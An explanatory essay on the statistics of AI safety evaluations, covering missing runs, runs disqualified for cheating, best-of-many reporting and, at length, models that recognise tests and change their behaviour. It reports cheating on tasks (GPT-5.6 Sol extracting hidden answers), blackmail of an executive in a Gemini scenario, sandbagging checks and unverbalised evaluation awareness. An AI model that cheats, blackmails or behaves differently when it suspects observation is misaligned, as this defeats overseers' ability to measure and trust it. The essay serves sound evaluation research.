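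*Claude Opus 4.6*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's account of how it looked for refusals in its tests of dangerous capabilities. Another Claude model graded 1,000 randomly drawn transcripts for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unhelpfulness, and a researcher read those it flagged above set thresholds. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by Opus 4.6. The sample also included transcripts from partly trained snapshots and a version trained only to be helpful, so fewer than 1,000 came from the final model. Nobody seems to have read a sample of the unflagged transcripts, which would have shown how much the grader missed.

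Even a small number of crashes can seriously bias a result. Suppose a model damages its test environment in 5% of runs, and 60% of those runs crash, compared with 2% of the others. Only about 5% of all runs crash, but an evaluator who drops them will measure a damage rate of 2.1% instead of 5%. Restarting each crashed run until it finishes gives the same 2.1%, and the bias is harder to notice because no runs are missing from the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes launching six runs per task and often needing restarts because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Such restarts don't bias the result if their cause has nothing to do with the model. An evaluator can check this by keeping the logs of crashed runs and reading what the model did just before the crash.

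### Worst-case bounds

Often nobody knows how the missing runs would have turned out. The evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest failure rates consistent with the data by assuming first that none of the missing runs would have failed, and then that all of them would have. Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

Suppose an evaluator launches 1,000 runs, 150 go missing, and the model fails in 85 of the remaining 850. The observed failure rate is 10%, but the rate across all 1,000 runs could be anywhere from 8.5% (85/1,000), if none of the missing runs would have failed, to 23.5% (235/1,000), if all of them would have.

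The range is always as wide as the missing share, which is 15 percentage points here. Collecting a hundred times as many runs would not narrow it if the same share were missing. The bounds also have sampling error, which extends the range here to roughly 6.8% to 26.1%.

When few cases are missing, the bounds may be all an evaluator needs. Messing dropped three refusals from 144 responses in the AILuminate analysis and found about 94% of the rest safe. If graders had called all three unsafe, the share rated safe would have been 92%. The bounds are much less useful for rare behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 1% of observed runs and 15% of runs are missing, the rate across all runs could be anywhere from 0.85% to 15.85%.

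### Narrowing the range with a stated assumption

The evaluator can narrow the range by making an explicit assumption about m, the failure rate in the missing runs:

overall rate = 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × m

If the missing runs would have failed between half and twice as often as the others, their failure rate, m, is between 5% and 20%, and the overall rate is between 9.25% and 11.5%. Evaluators who drop the missing runs and report 10% are also assuming a value for m, exactly 10%, but they seldom say so.

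Working backwards from a decision can be easier. If the model must fail less than 12% of the time, the missing runs would change the verdict only if at least 23% of them failed, more than twice the observed rate. Readers who know why the runs are missing can judge whether that is plausible. A failure rate of 23% would be surprising if a network outage stopped the runs, but not if the model had deleted its own working files.

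It is better to collect evidence about m than to assume its value. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed interviewing a random subsample of the people who had not returned a mail survey. An evaluator could similarly choose 30 of the 150 missing runs at random and have people investigate them, either by reading partial logs or by repairing the fault and resuming from the last saved state. If 6 of the 30 turn out to be failures, the best estimate of m is 20% and the overall rate is 11.5%. The 95% interval for 6 out of 30 is about 8% to 39%, which puts the overall rate between 9.7% and 14.3%, ignoring sampling error in the observed runs. That range is less than 5 points wide, compared with 15 points without the investigations. This works only if the investigators can resolve nearly all of the runs they choose, since any they can't resolve are still missing data.

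### Runs disqualified for cheating

When a model cheats on a run, METR keeps the run in the data and counts it as a failure. This rule cut GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the choice of rule mattered so much that METR (2026) did not regard any of the results as a robust measurement. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR published the estimate under three rules:

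| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting every cheating run first as a failure and then as a success gives worst-case bounds on what the model could have done without cheating, at least for the cheating that METR detected. The true value is probably well below the upper bound, because METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. But the 11.3-hour estimate could be too low, because a model that finds a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly.

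Discarding the cheating runs produced by far the widest interval, even though it may look like a neutral compromise. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and discarding these runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. That leaves little data to determine where the curve falls to 50% success.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how often the model finishes a task within the rules. In an evaluation of misbehaviour, the cheating rate may be the most important result, and evaluators should report it separately. METR notes that the rate also depends on the prompts and the wording of the task instructions, so, like the horizon, it is not a fixed property of the model.

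### Deleting transcripts that mention a test

Some researchers remove transcripts in which the model remarks that it might be in a test, hoping to keep only natural behaviour. This can add bias even if the model's suspicion doesn't affect what it does.

Suppose a test has 500 crude scenarios and 500 realistic ones, each run once. The model misbehaves in 2% of the crude runs and 10% of the realistic ones, so its overall rate is 6%. It says that it may be in a test in 40% of the crude runs and 4% of the realistic ones, and these rates are the same whether or not it misbehaves. If the evaluator deletes those transcripts, 300 crude runs with 6 failures and 480 realistic runs with 48 failures remain, and the overall rate rises to 6.9%. The rate rises only because realistic scenarios now make up a larger share of the runs. An evaluator who thinks realistic scenarios matter more should openly give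 them more weight.

The bias can also make a model look more capable. Anthropic observed that when Opus 4.6 was stuck and believed that a problem was impossible or the environment was broken, it sometimes considered whether it was being tested. In one case someone had asked it to use a database that had never been set up. Deleting such transcripts from a capability test would remove tasks the model was failing.

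Deletion also leaves behind the transcripts in which the model suspects a test without mentioning it. In the UK institute's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, but when asked about a single interaction, it correctly identified it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time. The question may prompt the suspicion, so 45.5% doesn't estimate how often the model suspects a test unasked. Still, deleting 2.3% of transcripts can't be relied on to remove every one in which the model suspected a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less often than GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI warned in its system card that the model might be aware of tests without saying so. The same filter would delete fewer of the newer model's transcripts, so an evaluator comparing the two models' rates after filtering could mistake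 a change in what the models mention for a change in behaviour.

An evaluator who deletes transcripts can show how much the choice matters by publishing results with and without them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports both in a study of whether the written reasoning of 15 models mentions tailoring an answer to a user's preferences. The reasoning mentioned this more often when the preference was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, such as an email search. The filter for test-awareness removed 2.7% of the user-message transcripts and 0.9% of the tool transcripts. This difference could have distorted the comparison, but filtering reduced the gap by at most 0.2 percentage points for any model. The result might not hold for an evaluation that deletes more transcripts. Even in this study, a grader flagged 14.1% of one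 model's transcripts in one condition.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares subgroups instead. Kaplan trained two small models on harmful medical advice and measured how far their behaviour shifted on a set of questions. Their behaviour shifted no less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, which is mildly reassuring, although Kaplan does not rule out an effect. Comparing subgroups keeps all the data and lets readers see both groups.

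### An assessment that an evaluator declined to make

Sometimes an entire evaluation is missing. In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and related behaviour, access to two early versions of Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It declined to make a formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

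The UK institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and did publish a finding. It saw no sabotage of research, but said that evaluation awareness complicated the result. Apollo saw frequent remarks about evaluation, while the institute saw them in only 2.3% of interactions. The two organisations used different tests, which may explain the difference.

Apollo's reason for declining could bias comparisons of models based on outside assessments. If evaluators withhold assessments when a model recognises their tests, the published ones will over-represent models that don't recognise the tests, or at least don't say so. Leaving Opus 4.6 out of such a comparison in effect treats it as a typical model, while counting "no egregious misalignment" as a pass uses the evidence in a way that Apollo ruled out. Because Anthropic printed Apollo's statement, readers at least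 know that a result is missing.

METR's published time horizons have gaps too. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. METR said that its capacity was limited, that it published an estimate once the model was public and METR could stand behind the result, and that its list was not a complete record of the most capable models. It also said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. This standard keeps out unreliable estimates, but it could also remove the strongest models from a trend.

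Developers can influence what outside evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Readers who see only the approved reports cannot tell how often developers block such conclusions.

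### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer's published score can also be accurate but misleading because the developer left out other scores. Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented that Meta tested 27 private variants of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the highest score. They also found that providers could retract scores from unfavourable runs.

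Suppose a developer measures equally good variants K times, and the scores differ only through luck, with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best score will exceed the true value by an average of:

expected inflation = (expected maximum of K standard normal draws) × σ

The expected maximum is 0.56 for 2 tries, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. Going from 10 tries to 27 therefore raises the inflation by about 30%. Messing gives 1.95 for 27 tries and an increase of roughly 40%, but neither 1.95 nor 2.0 gives an increase that large.

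For a safety score, the developer would choose the lowest rate. If every variant misbehaves 10% of the time and σ is 2 points, the lowest of 10 measured rates will average about 6.9%, and the lowest of 27 about 6%. The ordinary margin of error on the chosen score does not account for this selection.

But Meta's variants were different models, and some were presumably better than others. If their true quality also varies, with standard deviation τ, part of the winner's lead is real. The expected overstatement is then the same maximum multiplied by σ²/√(σ² + τ²). For 27 variants with τ equal to σ, that is about 1.4σ instead of 2σ. With enough votes per variant, σ would be small and so would the overstatement. The published score would still describe the best of 27 candidates, which may not be the model that customers get.

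Messing simulated the effect of giving developers less noise to exploit, using data from a task in which AI graders rated political ideology on a five-point scale. With one grader and one wording, the score of the best of 10 configurations was inflated by 0.26 points on average. Averaging over eight wordings reduced this inflation by only 12%, while averaging over three graders reduced it by 30%. Combining three graders with five wordings reduced it by 46%. These figures depend on where a benchmark's noise comes from.

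The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen variant again and publish the second score. The second run should use new prompts and, where possible, different graders. If the variant ranked first partly because one grader happened to like its style, the same grader will inflate its score again.

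## Testing whether a model recognises evaluations and acts differently

Measuring the chosen variant again with new prompts removes the advantage of luck. But if a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the second score will be wrong in the same direction as the first. Survey researchers call the human version of this problem social desirability bias. People under-report behaviour that others disapprove of, such as drug use, and over-report behaviour that others admire, such as voting. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan, 2007) reviewed the research and concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether people have anything embarrassing to report and whether they answer an interviewer or a form. A pollster therefore can't apply one survey's correction to another.

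### Survey remedies and randomised response

Just as pollsters can replace the interviewer with a form, an evaluator can remove signs of an observer from the prompt, such as a line saying that a grader will assess the response. Promising the model privacy is less likely to work, because real users rarely tell a model that nobody is watching, so the promise may itself suggest a test.

In another method, the bogus pipeline, researchers connect people to a machine and claim that it can detect lies. Evaluators who can read a model's internal activity have a real but unreliable lie detector, so they don't need to deceive anyone.

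Randomised response protects people by adding noise to their answers. Each person flips a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on tails. No single "yes" reveals anything, but the researcher can still recover the overall rate. If h is the chance of heads:

true rate = (share answering "yes" − h) / (1 − h)

If the coin is fair and 55% answer "yes", the true rate is 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to a measurement whose false positives the researcher added on purpose.

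Randomised response transfers badly to AI models, and its use in safety evaluations is only an analogy. It requires a fair coin, and models are poor at choosing randomly. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred, and models remained biased even with a clock tool they could have used as a source of randomness. If a model's "coin" came up heads 60% of the time and the evaluator assumed 50%, the evaluator would estimate a true rate of 10% as 28%. The evaluator could flip the coin instead, but then the answer would no longer be private. The method also protects what people admit about themselves, whereas a behavioural evaluation records what the model does.

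### Asking a model to spot the tests

An evaluator needs to find out separately whether the model can tell a test from real use, whether it says so, and whether its behaviour changes. The most direct way to check whether it can tell the difference is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test.

Li and colleagues built EvalDetectBench on this idea. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 meant to represent deployment, and had 12 models classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful result or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose each model's questions from a pool of 20, because questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another.

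They summarised the results with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly drawn test transcript a higher score than a randomly drawn deployment transcript, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest AUROC in its family.

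An AUROC of 0.89 measures how well the model ranks transcripts, not the share of tests it catches. This is useful here because the ranking stays the same if the question makes the model equally suspicious of every transcript. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

The choice of transcripts affects the result too. Six models each rated real coding sessions written by all six, and all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the least test-like. Which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, even though all the sessions came from real use. Most of this effect seems to come from the style of the responses, since the writer's share of the variance fell by 63% when the raters wrote their own responses to the same opening messages.

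Li and colleagues correct for this by grouping the deployment transcripts by the writer's model family and by type (chat or agent). They calculate z, the number of standard deviations (SD) between a transcript's score and its group's average. They then convert z to the scale of the scores that the rater gives to its own family's transcripts, and move the original score a tenth of the way towards the result:

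corrected score = 0.9 × original + 0.1 × (own-family average + z × own-family SD)

Suppose a deployment transcript scores 1.0 in a group with an average of 0.6 and an SD of 0.4, so z is 1. If the rater's own family has an average of 0.4 and the same SD, the corrected score is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.98.

The correction raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it closer to the figure for transcripts from the rater's own family, but part of the gain may be an artefact. With five questions, a score can take only six values, so many test and deployment transcripts tie. The correction changes only the deployment scores, and in the example it breaks, in the model's favour, any tie with a test transcript that scored 1.0. The researchers call the method pragmatic and give no error bounds for it. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 was calculated before the correction.

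The wording of the question matters because a transcript can be a test in one sense and not in another. GPT-5.4 almost never judged that the purpose of a set of software tasks was to measure performance, but nearly always judged that the same tasks came from a benchmark. Both answers are reasonable for a test built from a real bug.

Models may also recognise only the format of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar classification on 37 open-weight models. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The researchers then varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Google's Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than chance.

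### Reading the reasoning and the activations

A person or a grader can read a model's written reasoning to check whether it mentions a test. This is easy when the reasoning is available, but many models write very little about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined 3,000 responses from each of six open models on an honesty benchmark. A deliberately cautious grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses.

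The same study also recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Averaging the differences in activity gave a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. A linear probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's activity lies along this direction. For all six models, the probe separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, though at several layers it did worse than guessing. The best-layer figure is somewhat inflated, because a model has dozens of layers and choosing the best one after seeing the results is another case of publishing the highest of many scores.

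The probe scores correlated only very weakly with whether the models' responses mentioned a test. The highest correlation was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B, and a random direction reached 0.134 on the same model. Rare mentions partly explain this, because they limit how high the correlation can be. If a fraction q of responses mention a test, even a probe that ranked all of those above all the others would have a rank correlation of only √(3q(1 − q)), or 0.39 when q is about 5%. The low correlation therefore can't show that the model's remarks are unrelated to what it represents internally, but it does show that neither measure can replace the other.

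Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that relying only on a model's remarks about being tested can miss differences in its behaviour. They trained coding models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because this behaviour was trained in, the result shows that a hidden difference is possible, but not that it is common.

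The amount of recognition a study finds can depend on how it measures recognition. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* and found that awareness rises with size along a regular curve. Nayan and colleagues asked the models directly and found that a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the AUROC, whereas training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. Larger models may represent the difference between evaluations and ordinary use more clearly without reporting it much better.

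Santiago Aranguri, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, proposes a measure that falls between counting remarks and using probes. At each sentence break in the model's reasoning, it calculates the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" next. With a single run of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, this separated harmful test prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the remarks the model actually wrote reached 0.75 after 100 runs. Because the test prompts were harmful and the chats mostly weren't, both methods may partly be detecting harm.

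Within the test prompts, whether a particular run mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variance in this measure, compared with 24.9% for whether any run of the same prompt mentioned one. Suspicion seems to depend more on the prompt than on the run. This is another reason not to delete the transcripts that mention a test, since the model was probably about as suspicious in the remaining runs of the same prompt.

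### How recognition would bias a result

Suspicion biases an evaluation only if it changes what the model does and is more common in tests than in deployment. If the test otherwise matches deployment, and suspicion has the same effect in both:

bias = (share of test runs with suspicion − share of deployment runs with suspicion) × change in the misbehaviour rate due to suspicion

Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 20% of real ones, and suspicion lowers its misbehaviour rate by 5 percentage points. The evaluation will report a rate 3 points too low. If suspicion raises the rate by 5 points instead, the reported rate will be 3 points too high. The effect of suspicion on behaviour is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because a prompt that looks like a test often also looks more harmful.

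In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 52 harmful requests from FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety. The model refused 63.3% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test and 36.3% of the time when it didn't. This raw association is weak evidence about typical prompts, because Zhuang and Aranguri had picked requests that aroused a lot of suspicion.

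### Experiments that edit the reasoning

Researchers can test whether recognising an evaluation causes a model to act differently by adding or removing remarks about testing partway through its reasoning, then letting it continue. Schoen and colleagues (2025) did this while measuring covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information the user needs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that their edits changed how often such actions occurred. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), which summarises the views of Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing awareness increased covert behaviour and adding it reduced it.

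Aranguri and Bloom (2026) also found that sentences about being tested caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more FORTRESS requests. For each request, Zhuang and Aranguri then took one Qwen3-32B run that hadn't mentioned a test, replaced a sentence of its reasoning with "Wait, the user might be testing me", and generated 50 continuations. The model refused in 58.7% of the continuations.

In a broader study, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found instead that inserting a remark about testing into a model's reasoning had almost no effect on its answers. They tested eight open models, including Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, on four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted the remark a third of the way through the reasoning. Averaged over models, the effect size was at most 0.06 on any benchmark, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small.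 Removing remarks that the models had made themselves had an effect of at most 0.12, and runs with and without such spontaneous remarks differed by no more than 3.7 percentage points. Jonnalagadda (2026) later set out to complement this study.

The effect depended on when the remark was inserted. When it came at the very start, the share of noncommittal answers to political questions rose by 11.3 points. Knecht and colleagues take this as a sign that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

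Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Qwen3-32B, the model Zhuang and Aranguri used, produced most of the safety effect that Knecht and colleagues did find. But Kimi K2.5's behaviour barely changed on their safety items and did change on FORTRESS, so the tasks or methods must also matter.

One likely reason is how much room the model has to improve. Knecht and colleagues used ordinary safety and alignment items, on which unsafe behaviour was already rare. If suspecting an evaluation halves the rate of unsafe behaviour, the rate falls by one percentage point for a model that misbehaves 2% of the time and by 25 points for a model that complies with half of all jailbreaks.

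Knecht and colleagues compared each remark about testing with a neutral reflective sentence inserted at the same place, whereas Zhuang and Aranguri compared different remarks about testing only with one another. Some of the rise from 36.3% to 58.7% could therefore come from the word "Wait", which may prompt the model to reconsider whatever the rest of the sentence says.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested is difficult because the model tends to make them again. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning just before such a remark, 66% of the continuations soon produced another. Knecht and colleagues resampled up to 20 times to get a continuation without one, and often reached that limit. Resampling this way selects unusual continuations, much as dropping crashed runs selects unusual runs. The model may also still suspect a test without mentioning it. Both sides of the comparison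 then contain runs in which the model suspects a test, and the measured difference in behaviour will be too small.

### The kind of test a model suspects

Grouping all suspicion of being tested together can hide large effects. Zhuang and Aranguri separated remarks that the user was testing what the model can do, such as following complex instructions, from remarks that the user was testing what it is willing to do. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B refused. The right-hand column gives the range over five phrases about capability and six about safety.

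| Suspicion in the reasoning | Refusals when it arose spontaneously | Refusals after researchers inserted it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | nothing inserted |
| Test of capability | 42.6% | 48.8% to 61.6% |
| Test of safety | 79.8% | 60.4% to 70.7% |
| Both | 54.1% | not tried |
| Unspecified test | 77.2% | 58.7% |

Compared with the remark that didn't specify the kind of test, four of the five capability phrases lowered refusals and all six safety phrases raised them. But even with the capability phrases, the model refused more often than in runs that never mentioned a test. On these requests, suspecting either kind of test would make the model look safer than it is, though by different amounts.

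The largest gap between two phrases was 21.9 points, but one of them, "my ability to refuse", is an obvious hint to refuse. The effect was also concentrated in a minority of requests, and without the 21 that contributed most, the gap was 4.6 points. The pattern was similar in a second model, OLMo-3-32B.

Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it suspects that a scenario is artificial. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* describes three sets of scenarios in which the model could act unethically. In one, it had to guess a number from unreliable hints but could open the file containing the answer. In another, it could blackmail an executive who was about to delete it. Gemini was hardly more ethical in runs where it clearly recognised that the situation was contrived than in the rest. It behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the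 scenario for a puzzle or a role-play. In one blackmail run, it reasoned that the scenario was a "classic puzzle setup" with blackmail as the solution.

Google DeepMind picked these scenarios because the results were striking, and it did not test whether the suspicion caused the behaviour. In the number game the suspicion was also justified, because the prompt said that the problem measured reasoning ability. The results still undermine the common assumption that an evaluation the model recognises at least gives a lower limit on its misbehaviour in real use. If the model treats the evaluation as a game and would act differently in real use, the measured rate could be too high.

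### Labelling the prompt as real, graded or hypothetical

Evaluators who can't edit a model's reasoning can change the prompt instead. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with and without added text about the context. Without the added text, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, which fits the idea that models behave better under observation. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real.

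A label can change more than whether the model believes it is being tested. Calling a request real may make the harm seem more serious, or look like something only a tester would write. The average difference on 120 harmless requests was only 0.14 points, so random variation in the testing software can't explain these drops.

Individual models moved in opposite directions, which the averages hide. Qwen2-7B's compliance rose by 30 points when the request was labelled hypothetical, while another model's fell by 44 points under a different label. Of 140 combinations of model and label, 21 showed a statistically significant effect. Only one did when Nayan and colleagues scored the same responses by keyword search instead of with an AI grader. A poor grader can therefore hide an effect of evaluation awareness.

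Hypothetical wording had a large effect in other work too. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests* reports that QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, carried out 69.7% of harmful tasks described as hypothetical and 36.2% of those described as real. In a third experiment, by Nayan and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of the time when a task was real and 10.7% when it was hypothetical, but complied about equally often (11.2% and 11.4%). Ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals, so a fall in refusals doesn't always mean a rise in harm.

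These results don't necessarily conflict, because the labels suggest different things. "Hypothetical" implies that an answer will have no consequences, so a model can reasonably become more willing to help. Mentioning a grader implies that someone will judge the answer, which can reasonably make the model more cautious.

### What developers report about recent models

Developers' reports suggest that recognition is increasing faster than its effect on behaviour. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions evaluations significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour so far. In the Mythos 5 card, from the same month, it describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and notes that the model doesn't always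 mention this awareness.

A model can mention being tested more often without recognising tests more often. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Anthropic also analysed the model's internal activity and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

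The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, found that Beam mentioned tests significantly less often than another model, Inkling 1T, when both were given the same prompts and scored by the same grader. Rates from different companies' reports aren't comparable, because each company uses its own scenarios and definition of a mention.

### Measuring the direction for one model and one test

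An evaluator can estimate the effect of suspicion by running each scenario in two versions, one with a cue that suggests a test and one with a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place. The difference between the two misbehaviour rates estimates the effect of the cue. Several cues are better than one, because a cue suggesting a safety test may have the opposite effect to one suggesting a puzzle. The evaluator should also read the model's reasoning or use a probe to check that each cue changed the model's suspicion as intended.

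For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed in each version is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in a behaviour's rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 runs per version, but a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700. Many evaluations therefore have too few runs to detect that suspicion has halved the rate of a rare behaviour. A difference close to zero can also mean that the model suspected a test even without the added cue. The scenarios need to be realistic enough that the model doesn't suspect a test in most runs of the neutral version. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator has to reduce the suspicion some other way, such as by steering the model's internal activity.

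A result for one model may not carry over to the next. Suppose a model suspects a safety test in 20% of runs and misbehaves in 2% of those. In another 20% it treats the scenario as a puzzle and misbehaves in 18% of those. It takes the scenario at face value in the remaining 60% and misbehaves in 10% of those. The overall rate is also 10%, because the effects of suspecting a test and seeing a puzzle cancel. If the next version takes half of the puzzle runs for safety tests instead, the overall rate falls to 8.4%, although the model behaves no better when it takes a scenario at face value.

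## Adjusting an estimate when the model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an evaluator can treat recognised and unrecognised runs as two strata and reweight them to match deployment. Suppose the model recognises the test in 80% of runs and misbehaves in 2% of those, but misbehaves in 6% of the other 20%. Then:

raw rate = (0.80 × 2%) + (0.20 × 6%) = 2.8%

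Suppose also that the model suspects a test in only 5% of similar real interactions. Replacing the test shares with the deployment shares gives:

adjusted rate = (0.05 × 2%) + (0.95 × 6%) = 5.8%

The adjusted rate is twice the raw one but much less precise, because it depends almost entirely on the unrecognised runs. In an evaluation of 1,000 runs, only 200 are unrecognised, and 12 of those fail. The 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for the raw rate and 3 for the adjusted one. If the model recognised 99% of the tests, only ten unrecognised runs would remain, and with a true failure rate of 6%, all ten would pass more than half the time.

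Reweighting cannot help when an evaluation has practically no unrecognised runs. According to the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted in a blog post by Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results from three families of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In all three, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic expected it to be just as aware in the runs where it said nothing, because the test set consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios.

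### What the adjustment assumes

The calculation assumes that the evaluator has measured recognition correctly, that recognised and unrecognised runs are otherwise alike, and that the model behaves in deployment as it does in tests it doesn't recognise.

Models often recognise a test without saying so, so an evaluator who relies on their remarks will count some recognised runs as unrecognised. Suppose the model silently recognised the test in half of the runs counted as unrecognised. If it misbehaved in 2% of those, the same rate as in the other recognised runs, it must have misbehaved in 10% of the rest to produce the observed 6%. The adjusted rate is then 9.6%. Counting a few unrecognised runs as recognised hardly changes the result if the deployment share is right.

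Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions to measure how often Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of recognising a test. In automated behavioural tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed such signs, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% showed ambiguous signs. In internal coding work, seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed signs.

The correction also depends on whether recognition is counted by turn or by conversation. When Anthropic counted conversations instead of turns, about 29% of test conversations showed unspoken awareness. The seven coding turns came from at most 1.5% of the coding transcripts. If recognition lowered misbehaviour by four points, as in the example, the correction would be 0.3 points using turns and 1.1 points using conversations. An evaluator who reports the share of conversations with misbehaviour should also measure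 recognition by conversation.

Anthropic also built a linear probe for awareness, but its scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with the descriptions, so the two tools would sort runs into different groups. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to put a marker in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, but never to mention the evaluation in words. Comparing a tool such as the probe with the marker would show how often the tool is wrong, at least for that model.

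The recognised scenarios may also differ from the others in ways that affect behaviour. Let r be the rate at which the model would have misbehaved in the recognised scenarios if it hadn't recognised them. If deployment has the same mix of scenarios, and the 5% of interactions that arouse suspicion are of the kind the model recognises in tests, then:

adjusted rate = (0.05 × 2%) + (0.75 × r) + (0.20 × 6%)

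The simple adjustment sets r at 6%. If the recognised scenarios were less tempting and r is 3%, the adjusted rate falls to about 3.6%. If r is 2%, recognition made no difference and the raw rate of 2.8% was right. If the recognised scenarios were more tempting and r is 10%, the adjusted rate is 8.8%. Comparing recognised and unrecognised runs of the same scenario would help to estimate r, but suspicion seems to depend more on the prompt than on the run, so few scenarios are likely to have many runs of both kinds.

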